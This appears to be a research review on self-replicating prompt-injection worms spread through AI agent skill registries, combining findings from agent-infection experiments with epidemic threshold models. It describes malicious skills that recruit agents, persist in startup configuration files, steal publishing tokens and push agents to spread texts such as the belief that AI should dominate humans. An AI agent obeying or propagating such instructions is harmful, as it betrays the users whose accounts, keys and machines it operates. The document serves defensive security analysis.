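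Even if the number is right, it is weak evidence of how far a worm would have spread. AIR aimed its advertisement at people without technical training, who are probably less likely than developers to be logged in to a registry as publishers. There would have been 1,300 new sources if 5% of the agents could publish, as in the worked example, but only 26 if 0.1% could. Copies published from victims' accounts would also have lacked the advertisement and well-known repository that AIR used for the original, so they would have attracted far fewer installs.

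### Skills that recruit other agents

A few skills have been written to spread from agent to agent. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (February 2026) described one called "wake-up" as a semantic worm, which spreads through the meaning of its text rather than a software flaw. It invited agents to join a "collective consciousness" and told them to recruit others. Each new agent registered with an outside server and named the agent that had referred it, and the server kept a count of "infections". The skill also told agents to check in every four hours for new instructions. VirusTotal thought it was probably an art project or a social experiment.

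The "wake-up" skill was published on ClawHub, the first step of the loop, and its text was written to bring about the second and third. VirusTotal does not report how many agents installed it or followed its instructions. Even an agent that followed all of them would only have recommended the original listing to others, as in the *AgentWorm* attack. The skill could therefore have been a worm if the agents it recruited had recruited others, but it was not self-publishing.

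Its referral records list who recruited whom, information that was missing for the npm worms. Researchers could estimate R directly from the average number of recruits per agent, but VirusTotal's account does not include the records.

The same account describes "devinism", a skill that presented itself as a religion for AI and as a "benign memetic virus". It added reminders to the files that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of every session, so it could keep influencing the agent after the skill was deleted. This would keep an agent infected for longer, but it would not create a new listing in the registry.

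Guo and colleagues found a more explicit attempt among their 703 skills. Twelve of the skills targeted the agent itself instead of the machine it ran on. One of those twelve included a script to rewrite the agent's purpose so that the agent would collect other agents' instructions and spread the project to them. They classified the skills by reading their text and code, and they do not report that any agent did this.

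Other skills relied on their authors to find new victims. A ClawHub skill called bob-p2p made agents store their users' cryptocurrency wallet keys unprotected and buy a worthless token, according to SC Media's *Novel AI agent-powered crypto scam uncovered*. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) reports that the attacker advertised the skill through a fake AI persona on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The skill itself completed only the first three steps.

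Once installed, the ClawSwarm skills enrolled agents in an outside network, and a skill that Unit 42 examined made agents pool their users' money to buy a new cryptocurrency. Both kinds needed agents to install and follow a skill, so they too completed the first three steps. Both benefited from having many agents under one direction, but an agent can be enrolled without publishing anything.

The Paperclip clones went furthest towards the fourth step, finding publishing authority. Their malware searched for GitHub credentials and for npm and PyPI publishing tokens, then sent what it found to the attacker. Zenity Labs does not report that the malware used any of these to publish another copy, as Shai-Hulud did on npm.

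As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a skill causing its own republication. Few people have looked for one, which weakens the evidence that none exists. Liu and colleagues sorted malicious behaviour into 14 patterns and Guo and colleagues into 15 categories, and neither list includes self-copying. Both teams would have classed a skill that published copies of itself as something else, such as credential theft. Such a skill may also have been unable to publish during testing, because the keys in the test containers were fake.

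The pattern of ownership is better evidence that the known malicious skills don't include a large, unnoticed outbreak. A self-publishing skill would leave similar copies under the names of many unrelated people, most of whom had published harmless skills before. Instead, two accounts published 569 of the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, and one actor published more than half of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. This is what we would expect if a few attackers uploaded the skills themselves. Both collections could still be missing a small outbreak, or one among skills that nobody has flagged.

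## Whether agents take up and pass on an infection

No outbreak of self-publishing skills has been confirmed, so the main evidence on conversion (c in the registry formula) comes from experiments. Since 2024, researchers have built several self-copying texts and released them among agents in closed test systems, where the texts spread by email, chat message, shared file or skill. Agents often took up the infection when they encountered it. Whether it kept spreading depended heavily on how often other agents encountered a copy and how well the copies survived.

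### From email assistants to OpenClaw agents

One of the first worms of this kind was Morris II (2024), which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built to spread among email assistants. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, these assistants stored incoming mail automatically and looked up old messages when they wrote new ones. An infected message could therefore end up in an outgoing email and then in the recipient's stored mail. Lee and Tiwari (2024) later described Prompt Infection, in which agents that work together pass a malicious prompt directly to one another.

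*AgentWorm* argues that earlier worms stopped once the infected text left an assistant's working context. Its own worm gets the agent to write the instructions into a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. In a test of 90 infected agents, the instructions were still in that file after five restarts for all 90.

To measure infection, the researchers ran several OpenClaw agents on one machine, each with its own settings and connected only by a simulated chat channel. In each trial, an infected agent tried to infect a clean one by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a malicious skill or sending the instructions as text. The team tested each combination of these three routes, three harmful payloads and five models 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the clean agent stored the instructions, carried out the payload after a restart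 and then passed the infection on in an ordinary conversation.

Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. The success rate was 82% for the skill route, 55% for text and 51% for web links. Across models, the skill route's rate ranged from 53% for Kimi-K2.5 to 91% for Minimax-M2.5. The researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, so these figures don't account for agents that decline to install one. This suits the registry formula, which counts installs separately in λ.

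The worm succeeded more often with repeated attempts. An infected agent could make up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight conversational turns. Across all three routes, the first attempt succeeded in 22–62% of trials, depending on the model, and counting all attempts raised that to 40–84%. A skill could also get repeated chances, because an agent rereads the skill's instructions each time it uses the skill.

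The same team adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separate open-source agent that loads only a skill's name and description at startup, as the Agent Skills format prescribes. The adapted skill succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model, partly because some conversations never prompted Hermes to open the skill's full instructions. Loading a skill in stages can therefore prevent some infections as well as delay others.

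The researchers also let the worm pass from agent to agent in chains, stopping each chain after five hops. The mean length was 4.8 hops for skills, 4.1 for web links and 3.0 for text. The 30 skill chains completed about 144 of a possible 150 hops, so at least 24 chains reached the limit. The mean therefore doesn't show where those chains would have ended. If every hop succeeded with the measured probability of 96%, a chain without a limit would average 24 hops.

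However, the infected agents in these long chains only recommended the attacker's original listing, so removing it could have broken every chain at once. The test therefore shows that agents readily adopt a skill's instructions and repeat a recommendation, but it leaves out the last two steps of the loop, finding publishing authority and releasing a copy.

### The projection for 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* projects how an infection would spread among 40,000 agents, assuming five contacts per cycle. Under that assumption, each infected agent causes 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle, depending on the model. The paper concludes from this projection that clean-up alone cannot prevent a large outbreak.

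Its own model doesn't support that conclusion, because the paper tried only two clean-up rates, 5% and 50%, and the threshold lies above both. Let b be the number of new infections per infected agent per cycle. Early in an outbreak, one infected agent becomes 1 + b infected agents by the end of a cycle. If operators then clean a share γ of them, (1 + b) × (1 − γ) remain. The worm dies out if this product is below one, which means

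γ > b/(1 + b).

Operators would have to clean 67% of infections per cycle for b = 2.0, and 81% for b = 4.2. The paper's continuous-time equations give the same threshold. One of the paper's curves also shows clean-up ending an outbreak. With a single contact per cycle, b averages 0.63 across the models and the threshold is 39%, so cleaning half of the infections is enough.

Cleaning 67–81% per cycle may still be very difficult. The calculation assumes that clean-up also reaches newly infected agents in the same cycle, before they infect anyone. If each agent had a full cycle to spread the worm first, it would infect at least two others on average, and even cleaning every agent afterwards would be too late to stop the spread. A cycle is one round of contacts, which might take minutes or days, so operators can't tell from the percentages alone how fast they must act.

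The paper's success rate also understates spread in one respect, because it includes only agents that ran the harmful command, and some agents passed the infection on without running it. Counting every agent that passed it on raises the rates from 40–84% to 55–95%, and the clean-up threshold to between 73% and 83%.

The number of contacts has a larger effect, and nobody measured it. *AgentWorm* predicts slower spread in practice because channels carry many other messages, people may notice a strange request, and some operators change the default settings. Platforms may also shorten or block the messages. If these obstacles cut successful infections to a tenth of the projected number, b would lie between 0.20 and 0.42, and cleaning 17–30% per cycle would be enough.

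### Measuring R through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closer to a measured reproduction number, because it reconstructs who infected whom. In its simulations, each user has a personal assistant that runs on OpenClaw. The assistants can't message each other, but they read and write files that their users exchange. An infected file gets an assistant to store an attacker's goal in its memory and to add the attack to files it writes later. Each of these files can infect many readers, as a listing in a registry could.

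The researchers measured conversion in 36 small simulated groups of 3 to 12 people. They then measured R in three larger communities of 30 people, each starting with three infected files, and ran each community once with each of four models. In the table, early R covers agents infected in the first 15 time steps, and later R covers those infected in steps 16 to 30.

| Model | Conversion per infected file read | Early R | Later R | Agents infected in the larger communities |
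|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.69 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.76 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.94 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

The model with the highest early R does not have the highest conversion. Kimi's early R is based on 25 early infections, and one of those agents infected 19 others. Without that agent, it would be about 1.4. The other estimates are based on similarly small numbers, so the differences among models may be due to chance.

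Spread was very uneven. In the larger communities, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the agent whose files the most other agents read. In one run, a file from step 5 was still infecting new readers 41 steps later, and it led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections. Deleting the attack from the memory of the agent that wrote the file would have left the file in circulation.

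In the smaller groups, low exposure limited spread more than resistance did. When a clean assistant read a file, the file was infected only 18–55% of the time, depending on the model. A skill worm could face the same limit if few people install its listings, even if nearly every agent that installs one becomes infected.

Although early R was above one, the number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps. Users across the community made only about three requests per step, which capped the number of new infections. There was also little room for exponential growth, because going from three infected agents to 30 takes only three or four doublings. In a registry with tens of thousands of agents, infections could grow exponentially for a long time at the same early R if installs kept pace.

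These values of R don't carry over to a real registry, because the researchers fixed in advance who would read which file and when. They designed the larger communities so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially infect everyone. Conversion is more useful for other settings because it measures what happens once an agent has met an infected file. But it counts all agents that stored the attacker's goal, including some that had lost the instructions for spreading it. In the smaller groups, DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants stored the goal in 98% of cases but kept enough to spread the attack in only 71%.

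### Agents that write infected skills

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a step that *AgentWorm* left out, in which an agent produces a new infected skill. The programming agents in the study keep a library of tools they have written. Before each task, the software shows the agent the five entries that best match the task, and afterwards the agent can add a new one. These skills are executable code rather than folders with a SKILL.md file, but agents copy and adapt them in a similar way.

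The researchers planted eight malicious skills among 232 harmless ones and had six models work through 153 programming tasks. Depending on the model, agents added an infected skill of their own in 20–42% of tasks. A planted skill was among the five entries shown to the agent in 78% of tasks, and agents that saw one copied its harmful pattern 26–53% of the time. The planted skills contained material designed to encourage copying, but even without it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an infected skill in 11% of tasks.

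The test favoured copying because the researchers asked for a reusable tool in every task and chose tasks for which such tools were relevant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote infected skills in 42% of the chosen tasks, compared with 26% of a broader set of 500. The library also accepted whatever the agent wrote, so in terms of the registry formula, the researchers assumed publishing authority and measured what an agent would do with it.

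The team then removed the planted skills after the first round and let the agents continue for five more rounds, replacing half of the library with newly written skills each time. The infection persisted in three of the six models. By the last round, Qwen3 was writing infected skills in 68% of tasks, about twice its starting rate, while Gemma4 had risen slightly to 29% and Devstral had held steady. The infection faded slowly with GPT-OSS and collapsed immediately with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax.

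DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied most often at the start, so willingness to copy doesn't explain these differences. Its new skills were too specific to match later tasks, so the infected ones no longer appeared among the five entries. Qwen3 and Gemma4 wrote more general tools, and infected tools kept appearing in about 65% of tasks. A self-publishing skill would likewise spread only if people had a reason to install its copies.

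Wu, Shi and colleagues summarize this in a formula for R, the expected number of new infected skills from each existing one. R is the copying rate multiplied by the number of times agents retrieve the skill per round and by the share of new skills that survive replacement. The formula wrongly predicted that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection would sustain itself, possibly because the infected copies competed with each other for the same five places. Near-duplicate listings would compete for the same searches in much the same way, so an estimate of R from one isolated listing could be too high.

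These results each concern one agent and its own library, so they don't show that an infection would pass between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also reports that, in an extension of *EVOMAL*, infection spread through social posts but did not reach a second hop. Copying a harmful skill once is easier than producing a copy that makes the next agent copy it too.

### Messages within and between teams

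In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested chains of agents on three platforms, which they kept anonymous while the developers worked on fixes. One message got the first agent to save instructions in a file that it read again at a scheduled check-in. The agent then sent the instructions to a shared channel, where the next agent picked them up. In each test, the infection reached three agents without human help, and one chain crossed between platforms.

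GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash followed the instructions in 100% of tests. The results don't include the number of trials, which could be very small, and both models were old by 2026. The experiment is more informative about timing. An infected agent spreads the worm at its next check-in, so the generation time is roughly the interval between check-ins. If agents check in every few minutes, the worm could go through several generations before anyone looked.

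Ideas can also spread among agents without a fixed set of commands. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instructed one member of a six-agent programming team to spread a belief and let each agent run for 30 turns. They counted another member as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

Harmless beliefs, such as concern for whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Agents without a task or identity were more susceptible than busy ones. A skill's instructions reach an agent in the middle of a task, which may make the agent more likely either to overlook them or to follow them.

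Spread was much weaker when the first agent could contact only one teammate, which then had to persuade the other four. The infection reached those four in some runs but usually failed at this second step. Papadopoulos and colleagues had selected the original instructions for how well they spread directly to a whole team, but the converted teammate wrote its own messages, which were often less persuasive. Overall, the researchers judge the risk to be real but limited at present.

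In September 2026, OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, a report on malicious instructions that emerged during adversarial training of its own models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that the instructions copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages over several hops, but that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. Self-copying instructions can therefore arise during automated training, but this is not evidence that they would spread among deployed agents.

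### A range for conversion

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether coding agents follow malicious skills. They turned 471 real harmful commands into 2,826 ordinary-looking skills and gave these to Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI tried to carry out the harmful command about 96% of the time and Qwen Code 72–74%. An agent explicitly refused for safety reasons in only 2% of runs. In most of the other runs where the attack failed, the agent overlooked the instruction or mentioned it without acting on it.

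Each study measures a different part of conversion.

| Study | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Agent tried to run the skill's harmful command | 72–96% |
| *AgentWorm*, skill route | Agent stored the instructions, ran the payload and recommended the skill | 53–91% |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Assistant stored the attacker's goal after reading an infected file | 69–100% |
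| Wu, Shi and colleagues | Agent copied the harmful pattern after seeing an infected skill | 26–53% |

The most relevant row depends on how a self-publishing skill copies itself. If the skill includes a script that publishes it, the agent only has to run that script, and conversion may be close to the rate Yang and colleagues measured. If the agent has to write the new skill itself, the last row is a better guide. With the other factors as in the earlier worked example, R is four times c. R would then be between 2.9 and 3.8 at the rates for running a command, and between 1.0 and 2.1 at the rates for writing a new skill.

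On those assumptions, the agents' own resistance would not keep R below one in either case. But the assumptions include ten installs a day for every listing and a 5% chance that an infected agent publishes. Halving either number would lower the range for agent-written skills to 0.5–1.1.

The measured rates may also be too high for a typical attack, because the researchers searched hard for texts that spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* searched separately for each model until an attack reached a second assistant in more than half of development runs. This took 109 runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The search on Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 runs, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. More resistant models therefore required longer searches, but even the search on GPT-5.6 Luna cost only about $200 in calls to that model.

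Agents might also be less likely to follow an instruction to publish a skill than the average harmful command. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code acted on only 38.5% of the skills that told it to send data out, while Gemini CLI acted on 95.5%. Publishing a skill also sends data off the machine, although it may look more legitimate than sending out a password. No experiment here measured how often an agent would publish a skill from its user's account because another skill told it to, and that rate is needed to estimate c.

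### Exact copies and rewritten ones

An agent could copy a self-publishing skill by uploading the existing folder unchanged, in which case every copy would be identical. It could also write a new skill from the instructions it had read, and each new version could introduce changes that later versions inherit.

In the *AgentWorm* chains, 86–96% of hops succeeded when agents pointed each other to a fixed web page or skill, compared with 74% when they had to write out the instructions. The written-out instructions became vaguer along the chain, and an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from another agent.

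*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured the loss in more detail. In its main experiments, infected assistants sent their new files to a service run by the attacker, which restored the full text of the attack, so the high infection rates don't show how well assistants copy the attack by themselves. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and without the service, the attack reached a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 12%.

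Most of the loss came from assistants leaving the attack out of the files they wrote. Assistants with the attack in memory omitted it from 32% of files at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. When they included it, they reproduced its copying instructions word for word in 72–80% of files. These percentages rest on few cases, with only 14 infected files at the second hop and five at the third. But the pattern makes sense, because an assistant summarizing a meeting has little reason to add an unrelated paragraph.

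In the main experiments, infected assistants retained both the goal and the copying instructions for at least 15 steps without measurable loss, but the attack disappeared when they wrote something new. An infection spread through skills would also be more likely to fail when an agent writes the next copy than during the wait before it.

Failed copies lower R directly, because a copy that can't infect other agents doesn't count toward it. If 68% of copies still work, an R of 2 falls to 1.36. If only 35% work, it falls to 0.7. A worm that lost 65% of its copies at every hop would need an R of about 2.9 under perfect copying to keep its actual R at 1.

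*Thought Virus* found that a bias introduced into one agent weakened but persisted as it spread through a network of six. A weakened bias may still have some influence because even a slight preference changes some answers. Partial instructions for publishing a skill are more likely to fail altogether, because publishing requires a complete sequence of actions.

Attackers can reduce the losses. Zha and Wang used an automated search to find instructions that better survived summarizing and paraphrasing. The resulting text kept its instructions to save and forward it more often than ordinary versions did, but the exact wording still changed easily. An attacker who can include a script can avoid the problem more simply by having it upload the files unchanged.

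### Whether variants could evolve

Inexact copying could also help a worm in the long run. If agents rewrite a skill each time they copy it, some versions may happen to attract more installs or persuade more agents. Those versions would be copied more often, so the worm could improve without its author doing anything. In a related forecast, the essay *frontier labs need an antimemetics division* describes the spread of ideas among language models as "remarkably tame" so far but predicts that this will change as models increasingly interact with each other.

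Selection run by researchers can improve a self-copying text. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model rewrite a pool of texts over several generations and scored them by how well they spread. Texts promoting different beliefs developed similar themes, including consciousness, persistence and science fiction, which suggests that selection pushed them in a consistent direction. The search on GPT-5.6 Luna also improved gradually after a long period of near-total failure, and no single change was responsible.

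In both cases, however, a program created variants on purpose, tested them and kept the best. A worm in a registry would have to find improvements through copying errors, and most errors seem to remove something it needs. Even deliberate changes often fail. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports attempts to improve the version that worked without the attacker's service, but every change tested did worse than the original text.

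Evolution matters more when a worm makes more copies before dying out. Suppose, as an invented example, that one copy in 1,000 is a variant with an R of 1.5. If the number of infections each copy causes follows a Poisson distribution, such a variant would avoid early extinction 58% of the time. If the original worm had an R of 0.9, each introduction would cause about nine further infections, and roughly one introduction in 190 would lead to a growing outbreak. With an R of 0.5, each introduction would cause only about one further infection, and the chance would fall to about one in 1,700. An R just below one therefore leaves little margin of safety.

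Selection could make a worm less harmful. In *Mind Viruses*, harmful beliefs generally spread less well than others. Security-critical goals also spread less well in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. With GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, the attack reached a second assistant in 57% of runs with mixed goals but only 33% with security-critical ones. A variant that lost its harmful payload but kept its copying instructions might therefore outcompete the original. It could still fill a registry with unwanted listings and expose publishing accounts to later attacks.

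A skill that uploads its files unchanged is the more immediate concern because it would avoid the losses of rewriting. But it would produce almost no variation for selection to act on, so it would not adapt by itself if agents or registries learned to block it. People, or models working for them, would have to create new variants. Worms on npm already change this way, as when copycats began to adapt Shai-Hulud after its source code appeared on GitHub.

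## How the shape of the network changes the threshold

Most of the formulas so far use averages, as if every infected agent could reach every other agent equally easily. But two registries with the same average number of installs can have very different thresholds if a few agents in one of them have most of the connections.

Kephart and White, at IBM, applied this idea to computer viruses in 1991. In their models, machines are points in a network, and a virus can travel only along the links between them. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), their later study of incidents among a large group of PCs, found that only a small fraction of known viruses had caused real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. The viruses that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which they attributed to local exchange of software. If people mostly share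 programs with the same few others, a virus soon reaches machines that already have it. A skill registry has much less of this local structure because anyone can install a stranger's skill.

### Why well-connected hosts count twice

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), tried to explain why some computer viruses survived for so long. They analyzed reports of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many disappeared within two months. The rest typically lasted six to 14 months, depending on the kind of virus, even though antivirus software could usually detect them within weeks. Yet each infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In a standard SIS model, where recovered hosts can catch the infection again, a virus lingers at such a low level only if its R is barely above one, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were true of all of them.

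They attributed this to the network's heavy tail, meaning that most hosts have few links and a few have a great many. The number of links a host has is its degree. Let s be the average number of times an infected host would pass the infection along one link before recovering, if the host at the other end were always susceptible. If every host has six links, R is 6 × s, and the threshold is s = 1/6.

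In an uneven network, a well-connected host has more links through which it can catch the infection and more through which it can pass it on. A randomly chosen link is 100 times as likely to lead to a particular host with 100 links as to one with a single link. The hosts that an infection reaches therefore have more links than average. Their mean degree is the mean squared degree of all hosts divided by the mean degree, so

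R = s × (mean squared degree) / (mean degree),

and the threshold is

s = (mean degree) / (mean squared degree).

This formula assumes an uncorrelated network, in which well-connected hosts are no more or less likely to link to each other than chance would predict. If they are more likely to link to each other, the threshold is even lower.

The following three networks all have a mean degree of six.

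| Network | Mean squared degree | Threshold for s | R when s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every host has 6 links | 36 | 0.167 | 0.3 |
| 90% have 4 links, 10% have 24 | 72 | 0.083 | 0.6 |
| 99% have 4 links, 1% have 204 | 432 | 0.014 | 3.6 |

The same infection would die out quickly in the first network and grow rapidly in the last, where 34% of links lead to 1% of the hosts. Simulation also supports the threshold for the even network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* reports a threshold of 0.164 in a simulated, almost even network with a mean degree of six.

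In a scale-free network, the share of hosts with a given degree falls as a power of that degree. If the exponent is between two and three, the mean squared degree grows without limit as the network grows, and in an infinite network the threshold is zero. However, a weak infection stays rare. When the mean degree is six and s is 0.05, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximate formula gives an infected share of only 0.25%. This is consistent with the viruses that lingered for months on few machines.

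### The eigenvalue condition

The degree formula ignores which hosts are connected to which. Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues proposed a more general condition in 2003, which *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) restates. It represents the network as a matrix with a row and a column for each host, with a 1 where two hosts share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The threshold for s is one divided by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Multiplying every entry by s gives a next-generation matrix like the earlier ones, so R is s times that eigenvalue.

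The arrangement of links also matters, as in a star network where one hub has 204 contacts linked only to it. The degree formula puts the threshold at about 0.01. But the largest eigenvalue is the square root of 204, or 14.3, which gives a threshold of 0.07, seven times as high. The threshold is higher because each contact can pass the infection only back to the hub. A popular skill whose users publish nothing is even less able to sustain an infection, because those users can't infect its publisher through the registry.

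The eigenvalue condition is most reliable for ruling out a lasting outbreak. In the SIS model, an infection below the threshold always dies out fast. A bound in the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) limits the average duration of an infection with an R of 0.5 among 40,000 hosts to about 23 average infectious periods.

Above the threshold, an infection may still fail to spread widely, especially if hosts become immune after recovering, as in the SIR model. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* gives the example of a ring in which each host has two neighbours. The largest eigenvalue is two, but an SIR outbreak stays small even when s times two is above one. The infection can spread only from the two ends of the infected stretch, and sooner or later it fails to reach the next host at each end.

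*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) claims that the largest eigenvalue and one constant determine the threshold for every published type of infection model. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* reports that this condition fails for SIR models, where it wrongly predicts a vanishing threshold in some large networks. It fails because a hub in an SIR model becomes immune once it recovers. In an SIS model, a hub can catch the infection again from the contacts it infected, and so keep an outbreak going by itself.

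For SIR outbreaks in networks without short loops, the review corrects the degree formula by subtracting one from the mean degree of the hosts reached, because the link that brought the infection can't carry it any further. If s is the chance that an infected host ever transmits along a given link, its threshold rises from 1/6 to 1/5 in the even network above, but only from 1/72 to 1/71 in the most uneven one.

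### Size and timing

Because real networks are finite, a heavy tail can't lower the threshold to zero, but it can bring it close even in a fairly small network. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculate that with 10,000 hosts and a power-law exponent of 2.5, the threshold is close to a tenth of what it would be in an even network with the same mean degree. By their formula, the threshold halves each time such a network grows eightfold. A registry could therefore cross the threshold just by growing, if its best-connected members gained links as it grew.

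A heavy tail also matters less if each host can infect only a limited number of others at a time. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* reports that the threshold then stays above zero, however heavy the tail is. A registry may limit how quickly an agent can publish, but a popular listing can serve thousands of installs at once.

The formulas also treat every link as permanent, while an install may be a single event. An agent that installed a skill last month and never updates it is safe from a version infected today. If the agent updates automatically, its old install remains a link. The order of events matters too, since an agent can't spread a worm through a release it made before it was infected. A map of all installs ever made would therefore include many links that can no longer spread a worm. *Temporal interactions facilitate endemicity in the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic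 model* (2016) notes that changing contacts affect the threshold differently in different networks, so no general correction exists.

### Publishers, listings and installing agents

Links in a registry have a direction, because infection passes from a publisher to the agents that install its skills and not the other way. For directed networks, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* gives a different SIR threshold. Give each agent an in-degree, the number of publishers it installs from, and an out-degree, the number of agents that install from it. If neighbouring agents' degrees are unrelated, the threshold for the chance of transmission per link is

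(mean in-degree) / (mean of in-degree × out-degree).

Suppose 1% of agents publish skills, 500 agents install from each publisher, and the average agent installs from five publishers. The threshold depends on how many publishers the publishing agents themselves install from.

| Publishers that each publishing agent installs from | Mean of in-degree × out-degree | Threshold per link |
|---|---|---|
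| 0 | 0 | None, since the worm can't spread |
| 5 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.05 |

In an even registry, where every agent installs from five others and has five installers, the threshold is also 0.20. Concentrating all installs on 1% of agents therefore does not change the threshold if those agents install as much as everyone else. It lowers the threshold only if popular publishers are also more exposed than average.

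The top 1% of skills on ClawHub get about a fifth of downloads, which looks like the kind of heavy tail that removes a threshold. But download counts don't measure how many skills the popular publishers install on the machines they publish from. If they install many other people's skills there, a worm could spread much more easily than the average number of installs suggests. If they publish from a separate machine that installs nothing, their popularity can't sustain a worm, although an attacker who took over one of their accounts could still infect many agents.

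*Multi-state epidemic processes on complex networks* models malaria and reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, unevenness in contacts among people and unevenness among mosquitoes multiply each other's effects, and an extremely heavy tail on either side is enough to remove the threshold. But contacts in that model work both ways, so a person whom mosquitoes bite often is more likely both to catch malaria and to pass it on. A skill's listing catches the worm from whoever can publish to it, however many agents install it. Popularity therefore helps a listing spread the worm but doesn't make it more likely to catch it, unless popular skills have more maintainers, any of whom could let the worm in.

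Ignoring the separation between two kinds of host can cause large errors in the estimated threshold. *Spreading of sexually transmitted diseases in heterosexual populations* (2007) compared two-sided networks with ordinary ones, using numbers of sexual partners from surveys in Sweden and the United Kingdom. For a population of a million, the two-sided thresholds were 53% and 130% higher than the ordinary estimates. A model that links agents directly to each other and leaves out the listings could be wrong by a similar amount, though possibly in the other direction.

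In a directed network, the chance that a worm causes an outbreak can also differ greatly from the share of agents it then infects. Agents that install skills but never publish any can make up most of the victims without spreading the worm. A worm can't spread through the registry to the skills of a publisher who never installs anything, but it could start in those skills and infect a large part of the network.

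The registry is a different kind of hub, since every skill listed by one agent passes through it to reach another. It doesn't become infected or send every skill to every agent, so the star calculation doesn't apply to it. In networks divided into communities, outbreaks tend to stay near where they started, but a public registry removes some of that protection by making each new listing available to every user. Because new installs go through the registry, its operator can also block all new installs of a listing at once.

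### Dependencies between skills

Infection can also reach an agent through a package its user never chose, if a package the user did choose requires it. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) mapped these dependencies on npm years before the first worm spread there. Installing an average npm package meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, and a very small number of accounts could have put malicious code into most packages. The package where ChainDrop began, keyv, is popular mostly because other packages depend on it.

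Skills are beginning to develop a similar structure. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analyzed 1.43 million skills listed on SkillsMP in June 2026. The skill format has no standard way to declare a dependency, so they built a tool that also searches the instructions and scripts for references. They found that 8.9% of skills directly depend on another skill, 15.5% on a software package and 22.3% on an outside service.

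These dependencies are very concentrated. On a scale from zero (perfectly even) to one, dependencies between skills score 0.925, compared with 0.87 in an earlier study of npm. The 20 most reused skills receive 14% of all links between skills. Of the skills with dependencies, 30% lead to a loop in which skills refer to each other, so installing one skill in the loop may bring in the rest. In one collection, 140 skills about Bitcoin custody are connected this way.

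If agents fetched all these dependencies automatically, an infected version of a widely reused skill would reach the users of every skill that needs it. But a reference in SKILL.md is weaker than an npm dependency, because an agent may ignore the reference or already have an older copy of the skill. Authors also often copy other people's skills into their own repositories, where the copies don't receive updates. These copies are safe if the original is infected later, but a copy made while the original was infected stays infected after the original is cleaned. The concentration score is therefore better evidence of how far a worm might spread than of how fast it would spread.

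### A new listing or a new version of a popular one

A self-publishing skill has to attract users to a new listing, while a new version of an existing skill already has them.

Suppose moderators remove both a new infected listing and a hijacked popular skill after two days. The new listing gets six installs a day, about the ClawHub median, so it reaches 12 agents. The popular skill has 5,000 installed copies, and a fifth of them update automatically once a day, so the infected version reaches 1,000 agents on the first day, besides any new installs. With the one-half conversion and 5% chance of publishing from the earlier example, the new listing produces 0.3 new publishing agents and the hijacked skill produces 25.

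Taking down the new listing after one day instead of two halves the number of agents it reaches. Doing the same for the hijacked version protects none of its 1,000 existing users, because they have all updated by then. Moderators would have to act within 12 hours to protect half of them. The registry formula, in which installs are proportional to the listing's lifetime, therefore works for new listings but not for updates, because most infections from an update happen early and there may soon be no existing users left to infect.

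A worm that starts in a popular skill may lose that advantage as it spreads. The 25 publishing agents may belong to people whose own skills have few users. If each agent's copies get only 12 installs in total, the next generation has 7.5 publishing agents and the one after that has about two. The outbreak ends with roughly 700 infected agents, 500 of them from the first listing. On the first day it would look like a fast-spreading worm, even though R is 0.3 for every generation after the first. ChainDrop may have behaved similarly after it left keyv.

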